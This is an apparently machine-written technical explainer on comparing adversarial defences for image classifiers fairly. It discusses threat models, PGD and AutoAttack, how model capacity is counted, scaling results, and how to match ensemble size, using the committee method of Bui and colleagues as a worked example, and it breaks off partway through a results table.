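# Fair comparison of adversarial defences: matching model capacity and ensemble size

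## What a comparison of adversarial defences measures

An adversarial defence is a way of training or building a machine-learning model so that it keeps giving correct answers when an attacker alters its inputs. Most research on such defences concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "lorry". A paper that proposes a defence normally trains a model with it, attacks the model, counts how many answers stay correct, and compares the count with that of a baseline, which is either an existing defence or a model with no defence. The difference between the two counts is the evidence for the new method, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else differed between the models. Often they differ in size, and both larger networks and groups of networks that pool their answers tend to be harder to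 fool, whatever the training method.

### The attacker and the limit

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine-learning system into an error. On its own, this definition is too loose for measurement, because an attacker with no restrictions could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A study therefore states a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, what they know and how far they may change the input.

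For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing), the usual limit on the attacker's changes is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. The limit is written as a fraction because researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Formally, no entry of the perturbation δ may exceed ε = 8/255 in size. This is about 3% of the range, too little for a person to mistake the picture for something else. But the attacker may change all 3,072 values of an image at once, each in whichever direction does most harm. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under such a simple restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

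A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker computed the alterations on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when that copy had been trained only on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attacks, because a model that withstands them also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse is not true.

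The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that rises as a network with weights θ moves away from the right answer y on input x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would push the loss up or down. PGD moves every value one small step in the harmful direction and repeats:

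$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and the projection Π returns any value more than ε from the original image to within that limit. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) trains its CIFAR-10 models against ten steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Starting from the original image, a value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. The later steps still matter because the harmful direction for one pixel can reverse once the others have moved. Attackers also often start from a random point within the limit, so that the search does not always follow the same path.

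### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of image defences, define it as the share of test images that a classifier f gets right under every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)\ \text{predicts}\ y_i\ \text{for all}\ \delta \in \Delta\,\big]$$

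where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The words "for all" cause the trouble. Nobody can check every perturbation of a 3,072-number image, and computing the exact value is intractable in general. Researchers run an attack instead. If the attack finds a perturbation that produces a wrong answer, the image has failed for certain. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the attack may have searched badly. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack can lower it without any change to the model. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

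To make such figures comparable, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of these raises the ordinary loss, and the other uses the gaps between class scores to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. A CIFAR-10 model by Mądry's group had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which fell to 44.04% under AutoAttack. RobustBench still uses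 AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible.

A comparison subtracts one upper bound on robust accuracy from another, and the result does not bound the true difference between the models. If the attack finds adversarial examples well on one model and badly on the other, part of the measured gap is an artefact of the attack. In an extreme case from *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), a network sixteen times as wide as another led it by 10.14 points under PGD but by only 0.41 points under a repaired version of the attack.

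### Training against the attack, alone or in committee

Most defences that have survived testing are forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against it as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, PGD produces altered versions, and the network takes an ordinary training step on those instead of the originals. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, a step computed at the worst perturbation lowers the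 worst-case loss. The theorem's exact conditions fail here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still observed the loss falling steadily. Training is slow because ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to each update of the weights. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and how small the worst-case loss can become depends on the size of the network.

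An ensemble, or committee, is a set of models that answer together. If member m gives class k the probability p_m(x, k), a committee of M members gives it the average,

$$f_{\mathrm{en}}(x,k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x,k)$$

and predicts the class with the highest average. This is the form in *Learning from Peers* (2025), a recent defence for committees, and Bui and colleagues average in the same way. They prove a small lemma about it. If every member gives the true class its highest score on some altered image, so does the average, and hence the committee can be wrong only where at least one member is wrong. It need not be wrong there. Suppose one member gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on an altered cat, while a second gives 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.6 to 0.4 for "cat", and the committee is right. Had the first member given "cat" only 0.6, the average would have been 0.45 and the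 second member's error would have carried the vote. A committee can therefore protect its members from one another's mistakes, but only to the extent that the members fail on different perturbations or fail without much confidence.

There are two basic ways to train a committee adversarially. The first treats it as a single large model. PGD is used to find one perturbation that raises the loss of the members' average, and all members learn from it. Bui and colleagues call this ADV-EN. The second attacks each member separately and trains it on the examples made against it. Bui and colleagues' own method reduces to this when its extra terms are switched off. Without such terms, the members do not influence one another, and the result is in principle the same as training M robust networks separately and averaging them afterwards. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*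 (2019) similarly notes that, in ordinary training, members that share data batches but no parameters are in effect independent if no term in the loss connects them. Many committee defences consist of such a connecting term. With either training method, a white-box test has to attack the average, since that is what the attacker faces.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trains one model on adversarial examples taken partly from other, fixed models. Despite its name, the method produces a single network, so a comparison should count it as one model.

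### The fairness rule and three different questions

A committee of three has three times the parameters of one member and does three times the arithmetic for each answer. If it beats a single network, its training method may have contributed nothing to the improvement. Bui and colleagues note that "model capacity has significant impact on the inference performance", so they compare their method with committ baselines that have the same number of members and the same architecture for each member. Capacity means how complex a function a model can fit, and researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters. The two matched baselines are ADV-EN and ADP. ADP rewards members for differing in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Bui and colleagues also report a single adversarially trained network, which is a useful reference point but is not matched to the committees.

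Using equal numbers of identical members gives each ensemble the same parameter count and the same arithmetic per prediction. This rule does not control how long each method trains, on what data, or how well the attack suits each model, and it is not right for every purpose. Carlini and colleagues observe that the motive for a study should shape its evaluation, so protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders calls for different tests from measuring the worst case of a car's vision system. The motive should also shape the choice of baseline, and a comparison of defences can answer at least three questions.

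Some comparisons test whether a method helps on a given network, so they keep the architecture fixed and change only the method. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, proposes a low-compute form of adversarial training. It follows an existing benchmark's protocol, which uses the same 18-layer network for every method on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and AutoAttack as the attack. Over four runs, the new method averaged 50.45% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. This is 0.46 points above LIET and 0.35 above NuAT, two earlier low-compute methods. A change of architecture could easily have outweighed such small gains, so they are meaningful only because the network is the same.

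To measure whether a defence helps for a given amount of computation or number of parameters, a comparison can include different designs but must hold that quantity equal. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, one method did better than the new one, but it trains against a multi-step attack, which takes several times as much computation. It is the better choice only for readers who have the computing time. For an ensemble, the natural comparison is with one larger network. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) compared an adversarially trained pair of networks with a single network widened to roughly the same number of parameters as the pair. Bui and colleagues' rule does not require that control, so two ensembles of three networks can be perfectly matched with each other even when one network of the same total size beats both.

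A leaderboard shows which finished system is best, which is useful to somebody who has to install a model soon. The systems need to share only the test. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues reproduce, one paper holds first and third place, at 66.56% and 64.58%. Its two networks differ in depth, and only the first is marked as using extra training data. The table therefore ranks trained models rather than the ideas behind them. Croce and colleagues warn that factors like architecture and extra data strongly affect the result, and they let users search the table by architecture, which comes closer to a comparison on a given network.

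Suppose a team trains a network of 50 million parameters with a new defence and reports a robust accuracy of 55%, compared with 2% for an undefended network of 5 million. Of those two systems, the first is the better choice. But if ordinary adversarial training on the same large network gives 54%, the new method improves on it by only one point. And if an ensemble that averages ten of the small networks, each adversarially trained, reaches 56%, the new defence is the worse choice for the same total number of parameters. The reported 53-point gap is accurate, but it could occur whether the new method was much better than ordinary adversarial training or worse.

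The choice of baseline also changes results when the baselines are real models, though less drastically. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated how much accuracy on unaltered images the defended models on RobustBench lose relative to undefended ones. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, the average loss was 12.01 points against the best undefended model on record. For the 96 that could be compared with an undefended model of the same or a closely related architecture, it was 7.59 points. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the choice of baseline. Many of these matches were approximate, using a related network where no published figure existed for the exact one, but the average loss for the 41 models with an exact match was similar, at 7.92 points.

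## Model capacity: how it is counted and how much robustness it buys

Researchers can't measure a network's capacity directly, so they use proxies. They usually count parameters, but some papers report the network's width or depth, the memory it needs, or the amount of arithmetic it does per prediction. These measures tend to increase together, but two networks that match on one can differ by a factor of ten or more on another.

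### Parameters, arithmetic and memory

Most research on image defences uses WideResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). These networks consist mainly of convolutional layers. Each layer takes in a stack of grids, called channels, and produces a new stack by sliding small filters, usually 3×3, across the old one. A layer that takes in c channels and produces c′ channels needs a filter for every pair, which makes 9cc′ weights if the filters are 3×3. In the name WRN-d-k, d is the number of layers and k is the multiplier applied to a base number of channels. Doubling k doubles both c and c′ and so quadruples the weights, whereas doubling d roughly doubles them.

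The networks trained in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follow this rule closely. At depth 82, widths of 4, 8, 12 and 16 give 20, 79, 178 and 316 million parameters. Multiplying the first figure by 4, 9 and 16 would predict 80, 180 and 320 million. The count grows more slowly with depth. At width 12, it rises from 53 million at 28 layers to 122 million at 58 and 178 million at 82, or about 2.3 million per added layer. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to size. WRN-28-12 has about a third as many layers as WRN-82-4, but it has 53 million parameters and WRN-82-4 has 20 million.

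Parameter count alone doesn't determine how much arithmetic or memory a layer needs. In a width-10 network, an early layer with 160 channels in and out has 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 weights, while a late layer with 640 channels has 3.7 million, sixteen times as many. Both do about 236 million multiplications per image, because the early layer applies its weights at 1,024 positions (a 32 by 32 grid) and the late layer at 64 (an 8 by 8 grid). The early layer also needs four times as much memory for its outputs during training, because it produces 163,840 numbers against 40,960 and the computer normally has to store them to compute gradients.

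Within the WideResNet family these differences mostly cancel, because every member has a similar mix of early and late layers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, a formula accurate to within 1% for their models. They also calculated that one training step on one image takes as many operations as 27 ordinary predictions, so a single prediction takes roughly 290 operations per parameter. A WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, needs about 10 billion operations (FLOPs) per image, and a WRN-70-16, with 267 million, needs about 77 billion.

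The ratio does not apply to other designs. The corresponding rule for ordinary training of language models, 6 × N × D, implies about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Convolutional networks reuse each weight across the whole image, so they perform far more operations per parameter. Parameter counts are reasonable for comparing WideResNets with each other, but a study that compares a WideResNet with a different kind of network should also report the operations per prediction.

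### Components outside the named network

RobustBench lists an architecture for each entry but no parameter count, and in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, several CIFAR-10 entries use more to make a prediction than the architecture column suggests. *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning*, a 2020 entry, is listed as a ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 51.56%. Only a note under the title shows that it is an ensemble of three models. The other ResNet-50 in the table has 49.25%. Anyone who compared the two by architecture would credit the method with a 2.31-point gain on the same network and miss the difference in ensemble size.

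The entries in sixth and eighth place are more explicit about their components. Both combine a ResNet-152 with a WRN-70-16, and the eighth adds a mixing network to help combine them. The aim is to get high accuracy on unaltered images without losing much robustness. Both can be compared with the WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which has the same architecture as the robust network in each combination and the same budget of 50 million generated images. It classifies 93.25% of unaltered images correctly and 70.69% under attack. The combination with the mixing network reaches 95.23% and 68.06%, and MixedNUTS, the sixth-placed entry, reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. The additional networks therefore raised ordinary accuracy by about two points and lowered accuracy under attack by about one to three points. Neither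 result shows whether one larger network with the same total number of parameters would have done better.

Some model names instead overstate the size. HYDRA, a 2020 method that removes weights from a network while keeping it robust, is listed as a WRN-28-10 with 57.14% robust accuracy. Only the note "Compressed model" indicates that it has fewer weights than the name implies.

Purification defences can add much more uncounted computation. They pass each image through a generative model meant to remove the attacker's changes, then give the cleaned image to a classifier. If the generative model needs G operations per step and runs for T steps, and the classifier needs C operations, a prediction takes T × G + C operations. If the two models have the same number of parameters, G equals C, and T is 50, the system has twice the parameters of the classifier alone but does 51 times the arithmetic.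 Matching only the classifiers would leave nearly all of this computation unmatched, and matching total parameters would still leave most of it unmatched.

A generative model that only supplies training images adds nothing to the finished classifier's capacity, so it should be counted with the training data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used such a model to generate up to 100 million additional images, and the classifier did not need it after training. Weight averaging also leaves the finished network the same size. It keeps a running average of the weights at successive training steps and uses that average as the final model. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compares this technique to an ensemble spread over time. Training requires storage for a second set of weights, but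 the attacker faces one network of the usual size.

### Gains from size under one recipe

Isolating the effect of size requires networks of several sizes trained with the same method and the same amount of data. The two papers just named provide such sets for CIFAR-10. Both use TRADES, a form of adversarial training from 2019 that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change an attack makes to the prediction. Rebuffi and colleagues added one million generated images and used CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. Gowal and colleagues trained each of three networks on 100 million generated images for the equivalent of 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, and also report results without generated images. The parameter count for the largest network in the table extends the counts by Bartoldson and colleagues to 106 layers.

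| Robust accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | WRN-106-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions, approximate) | 11 | 36 | 267 | 410 |
| Gowal and colleagues, no generated images | 50.64 | 54.44 | 57.14 | – |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 | 64.58 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 100 million | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 | – |

From ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16, robust accuracy rises by 6.5 to 7.6 points in every row, with the same method and data budget. Size helps much less on unaltered images. With 100 million generated images, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 87.35% to 88.74%, a gain of 1.39 points compared with 7.60 under attack. The gains in robust accuracy also shrink as models grow. Below 36 million parameters, each doubling adds between two and three points, though the step from ResNet-18 to a WideResNet also changes some details of the design.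 Between 36 and 267 million, each doubling adds about one point. The last step in the table increases the parameter count by about half and adds 0.38 points.

Other recipes give similar results. The April 2026 copy of RobustBench contains seven cases in which one paper reports an 18-layer network and a WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10, both trained with the same declared data. The larger network led by 3.88 to 6.98 points.

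Rival methods on the same network usually differ much less in robust accuracy. Three papers that trained a WRN-28-10 with one million generated images report robust accuracies of 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. Two more used 20 million images and reached 67.31% and 67.73%. On WRN-70-16 with one million images, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reports 63.35% and 63.74% for two settings of its own loss, and 63.58% for an existing method trained for twice as many epochs (passes through the data). Some of these gaps are too small to rank the methods, because results also vary between training runs. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten copies of a WRN-28-10 with ordinary cropping, robust accuracy was 54.44% with a spread of ±0.39 points, and with CutMix it was 57.50% ± 0.24. A paper that moved from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 while introducing a new loss could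 report a gain of three points even if the loss had no effect.

The choice of method also matters. Among WRN-34-10 networks trained without extra data, the one by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, and the best one, from the 2022 paper *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, scores 58.04%. Those 14 points are about twice the gain from size shown in the table, but many papers contributed to them. TRADES had already reached 53.08% in 2019, and adversarial weight perturbation reached 56.17% in 2020. The gains between later methods are small enough that a change of network can easily outweigh them. For example, the 2022 method scores only 51.06% on ResNet-18, so an unmatched comparison would put it two points behind TRADES on WRN-34-10.

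Network size can even change which of two methods performs better. Rebuffi and colleagues compared CutMix with the standard augmentation, which pads and crops each picture at random. Without added data, CutMix won on all four networks they tried, by 2.90 to 3.56 points. When they added 500,000 real photographs from another collection, CutMix fell behind on WRN-28-10, with 62.06% against 63.05%, but stayed ahead on WRN-70-16, with 66.56% against 65.88%. They attribute this to the smaller network lacking the capacity to benefit from so much varied material. Both comparisons are matched, but either one alone would have given a misleading answer about the method. Where resources allow, testing a second network size is more useful than measuring the first more precisely.

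Gowal and colleagues studied how the benefit of capacity depends on training data. They treated images from one generator as real data and tested on them. For training, they took 99% of the added images from a much cruder source and 1% from the generator, and raised the number of classes that this 1% covered from none to all ten. As coverage grew, large networks improved more than small ones, and at full coverage WRN-70-16 led ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. A large network can make use of training data that a small one cannot, so the gain per added parameter is not fixed.

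Comparing two networks that differ in both size and training data does not isolate the effect of either. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks differ in both. Their WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million generated images, and their larger WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million. More data and longer training can account for most of a gap that size. Gowal and colleagues raised their WRN-28-10 from 60.73% to 63.38% by going from one million images to 100 million and training for five times as many epochs. A smaller network can even outperform a larger one trained with similar compute, because it can process more images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, using about as many operations as Wang and colleagues had used for their WRN-70-16, with 267 million. The WRN-82-8 reached 71.59%, 0.90 points higher than the WRN-70-16.

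The broadest recent estimate of what size buys covers a different kind of attack. In September 2025 Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), tested 36 image models, none of which they describe as adversarially trained, and fitted the attack success rate to the logarithm of the number of parameters N:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

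Here the attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after they are altered. A model ten times as large has a rate 13.39 points lower on average, or about 4 points lower for each doubling in size. The rate is an average over six types of alteration: random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness; two families of overlaid geometric masks; added objects; common corruptions of image quality; and changes of artistic style. None of them uses the model's gradients or has a limit like 8/255. The figure therefore measures resistance to visible disturbance and cannot predict results under PGD or AutoAttack.

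The 36 models also differ in more than size. Larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the slope was −12.53 for model size and only −0.46 for data. Even so, the most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, while the formula gives about 20% for its 1.14 billion parameters. Good training data or a good method can evidently reduce the success rate as much as several doublings in size.

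### Why resisting attack takes more capacity

Mądry and colleagues use a picture to explain why robust models need more capacity. In it, a straight line separates two groups of points, and a square around each point marks everywhere the attacker could move it. The line may cut through some of the squares, and the points in a square that fall on the wrong side are adversarial examples. A robust boundary has to bend to pass between the squares, and a model needs more capacity to represent a boundary with many bends than a straight one.

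They tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They started with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, then repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn the digits well from ordinary pictures gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. As the network grew, training reached a lower worst-case loss. A comparison on small networks may therefore reject a defence that would have worked on larger ones.

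Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem in the same direction. It concerns smoothness, which they measure by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that produced it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot jump from one answer to another after a slight alteration. Suppose there are n training points with d numbers each, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Then, with high probability, every function f from a class with p parameters whose mean squared training error is below σ² by at least η satisfies

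$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n points somehow. To fit them smoothly takes about n × d.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take almost the same value on almost all inputs. Consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function can be near +1 or near −1 on a sizeable share of inputs, but not both, so its chance of fitting all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite class with log N ≈ p, so the chance of a fit is negligible unless p is at least about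 nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound. The bound holds for any training method, but only if the function has begun to fit the noise in the data, so stopping training before that point avoids it.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their result with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches roughly 95% at three million. Because the pixels of a digit do not vary independently, Bubeck and Sellke put the effective number of dimensions between 15 and 150 instead of 784. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, they predict that one to ten million parameters are needed. That is closer to the experiments than the classical rule of one parameter per data point, but they call the exercise highly speculative. Their theorem concerns changes measured by straight-line distance and the fit to training data, whereas the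 experiments capped how much each pixel could change and measured accuracy on new images.

Later theory has weakened the assumptions without closing these gaps. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a version for any distribution on a bounded space, in which the lower bound falls to the order of √(n/p). This bound lacks the factor d, so it no longer implies a need for n × d parameters. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size, so once there are enough data for their dimension, even a very large model cannot fit them smoothly. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, showed that a smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must have a larger worst-case loss on new data than on its training data. Their bounds are on the Lipschitz constant and do not give the number of parameters a robust network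 needs. Theory thus supports the claim that too small a network cannot be robust, but experiments are still needed to measure how many points of robustness a given increase in size adds.

Extra capacity adds little robustness without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, by factors from 0.5 to 2. They trained each version with and without adversarial examples. Accuracy on unaltered images rose with size throughout, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy without attack. This ratio peaked at a middle size for ordinarily trained networks but kept rising with size for adversarially trained ones, coming close to 1 against single-step attacks at double the usual width.

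The qualification about single-step attacks matters because they also trained their networks against single-step attacks. Under a multi-step attack with a limit of 16/255, their adversarially trained network of normal size got only 1.5% of images right. Robustness to multi-step attacks still tended to rise with size, with exceptions, but no network came near a ratio of 1. Undefended networks also do badly in current tests. The ordinary WRN-28-10 that the leaderboard includes as a reference has 36 million parameters, and its accuracy is 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

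### Wider networks at a fixed setting

One study appears to contradict all this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, observed that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it meets two conditions. The network must classify the unaltered image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the answer. They call the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right, the perturbation stability. Adversarial training balances the two through a weight λ:

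$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i) - L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises the damage an attack can do. TRADES has the same structure with a different measure of damage, and its inventors recommended λ = 6. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10, using TRADES with λ from 6 to 21, and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

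| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images at λ = 6 (%) | 76.26 | 84.44 | 84.90 |
| Perturbation stability at λ = 6 (%) | 69.33 | 68.27 | 67.25 |
| Robust accuracy at λ = 6 (%) | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| Best value of λ | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Robust accuracy at the best λ (%) | 48.01 | 55.61 | 56.43 |

At a fixed λ, the wider networks were more accurate but less stable. Between widths 5 and 10 the two effects cancelled, and quadrupling the parameters appeared to lower robust accuracy slightly. With λ chosen separately for each width, the widest network was again best, by 0.82 points. Ordinary adversarial training showed the same pattern. At λ = 1, the standard setting, width 10 trailed width 5 by 0.75 points, but at λ = 2 it led by 1.68 points.

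These results clearly show a loss of stability, but not a loss of robust accuracy at λ = 6. The difference of 0.27 points is smaller than the variation between runs at width 10 (±0.39), and it depends on the attack. When Wu and colleagues tested the same settings with three other attacks, including FAB and Square from AutoAttack, the width-10 network outperformed the width-5 network at λ = 6 under each one, by 0.55 to 0.88 points. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a setting suited to a small network leaves a wide network less robust than it could be.

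They also offer a theoretical reason. For a simplified, fully connected network whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove an upper bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input that grows with the square root of the width. The bound does not show that the gradient must grow, but they measured larger gradients in wider networks during training. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, because more parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may still settle on a less smooth one unless λ is increased.

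Using the same settings for every network therefore does not necessarily make a comparison fair. Researchers often choose λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one because tuning the large one is slow. Trying six values on a WRN-34-10 took Wu and colleagues 192 GPU hours. They propose a faster procedure, which tunes λ on a very thin network, records the ratio between the two terms of the loss, and adjusts λ while training the wide network to keep that ratio. It took 50 hours, including the tuning, and reached 56.46%, as good as the full search. Under AutoAttack their WRN-34-10 scored 54.73%, against 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same architecture. The learning-rate schedules differed a little too, but most of the 1.65-point gain probably came from the choice of λ. A new defence that scored one point above the original TRADES figure on a WRN-34-10 would therefore still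 score below TRADES with a better setting, even though the architectures matched exactly.

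## Holding the number and architecture of committee members fixed

When the defence is an ensemble, the number of members also has to match, because averaging several networks can raise robust accuracy whatever the training method. Write R(1) for the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network. A plain ensemble consists of M such networks, averaged, without the extra training terms of the method under test. The new method's gain over the single network then has two parts:

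$$R_{\text{new}}(M) - R(1) = \big[R_{\text{plain}}(M) - R(1)\big] + \big[R_{\text{new}}(M) - R_{\text{plain}}(M)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from having more members, and the second is the gain from the method. If a paper reports results only for the single network and the new ensemble, readers can calculate the sum of these gains but not either one separately.

### The method and its baselines

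Bui and colleagues ran a comparison that allows this split. In each step of their training method, PGD alters every image once against each member. A member learns to classify the original image and the version made against itself, as in ordinary adversarial training. The new part concerns the versions made against the other members. If a member gives the true class a high probability on such an image, it learns to keep doing so. If it gives the true class a low probability, it learns to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes. The loss for member n is

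$$\mathcal{L}_n = C(f_n(x),y) + C(f_n(x_a^n),y) + \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i\neq n}\Big[\lambda_p\, q_{n,i}\, C(f_n(x_a^i),y) - \lambda_d\,(1-q_{n,i})\,H(f_n(x_a^i))\Big]$$

C is the ordinary classification loss, and x_a^i is the image altered against member i. q_{n,i} is the probability that member n assigns to the true class on that image, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Both weights, λ_p and λ_d, are 1 in the robustness tests.

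Training a member to be unsure can make the ensemble's averaged prediction correct. Suppose one member assigns an altered image of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", while another assigns 0.1 and 0.7. The averages are 0.35 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", so the ensemble predicts "dog". If the second member instead assigned 0.1 to each of the ten classes, the averages would be 0.35 and 0.15, and the ensemble would correctly predict "cat".

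Bui and colleagues tested ensembles of two and three members. The baselines were a single adversarially trained network, an ensemble trained as one model (ADV-EN), and ADP combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the shared architecture was either ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, or a simpler network with four convolutional layers. The researchers did not match training time. With three ResNet-20 members, one pass through the data took 546 seconds for their method, 328 for ADP and 319 for ADV-EN.

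### Splitting the gain

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for three-member ensembles at the 8/255 perturbation limit, with ADV-EN as the plain ensemble. SPSA is an attack that estimates the harmful direction from the model's outputs instead of computing gradients.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Single network | ADV-EN | New method | Total gain | Gain from members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, PGD | 41.4 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 (33%) |
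| ResNet-20, AutoAttack | 16.1 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 (49%) |
| ResNet-20, SPSA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 (58%) |
| CNN, PGD | 38.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 (32%) |
| CNN, AutoAttack | 25.1 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 (6%) |
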